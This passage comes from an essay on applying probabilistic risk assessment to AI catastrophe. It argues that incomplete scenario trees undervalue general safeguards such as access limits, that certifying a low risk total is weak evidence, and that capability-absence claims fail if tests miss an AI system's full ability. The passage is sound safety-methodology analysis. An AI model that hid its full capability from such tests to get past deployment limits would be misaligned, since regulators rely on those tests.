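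The ranking can go wrong when a safeguard also protects against unlisted routes. Suppose the listed routes to catastrophe have a total probability of 4% and the unlisted ones 6%. A filter for one known type of attack cuts the listed total by 1 percentage point. Limiting what the AI system can access cuts the probability of every route by a fifth, which removes 0.8 points from the listed total, so the filter looks better. When the unlisted routes are included, the access limit removes about 2 points, twice as much as the filter. An incomplete tree therefore tends to favour specific fixes over general protection, and analysts should allow for this when they compare the two.

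### Certifying a low total

Touzet and colleagues outline a system in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with preset limits before allowing deployment. The history of PRA calls this use of risk models into question more than any other. An estimate just below the limit would pass, and it could be that low because the model omits a scenario rather than because a danger has been removed. Jackson and colleagues accept that enforcing such limits may require an upper bound on the risk, while a lower bound or a general direction may be enough for choosing between safeguards.

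A risk model with missing scenarios can better support a claim that risk exceeds a limit than a claim that it stays below one. Murray and colleagues give an example of the first kind, in which they are 90% confident, given a certain benchmark score, that expected yearly damage exceeds $1 billion. Finding another route to harm would strengthen that conclusion, although finding a missing defence could overturn it. The opposite claim, that damage will stay below $1 billion, depends on having found all the important routes.

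It would take too long to confirm a low estimated probability of AI catastrophe from experience, as it would for a reactor, and AI systems will change many times in the meantime.

Other industries do not rely on PRA alone for their worst hazards. Touzet and colleagues report that nuclear regulators also require plants to withstand specified accidents under pessimistic assumptions. The U.S. Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which certifies that submarines will stay watertight, relies on measurements, tests and records of materials. It does not accept probabilistic estimates as evidence because nobody can verify them, though engineers still use probabilistic methods to study new submarine hazards, such as lithium-ion battery fires. Applying SUBSAFE's rule to AI would be difficult because developers do not design a model's internal workings part by part and cannot yet verify its behaviour as the Navy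 can test a hull.

The strongest case for a low total probability would be that the AI system lacks something every route to the catastrophe requires. If a system cannot carry out any of the difficult steps in an attack on a power grid, analysts don't need to list every way it might combine them. The Reactor Safety Study used similar reasoning when it argued that a large release requires molten fuel. Such a claim is easier to test than a product of many small probabilities, but it depends on the tests measuring the system's full ability, and the results no longer support it once the developer improves the system or gives it new tools.
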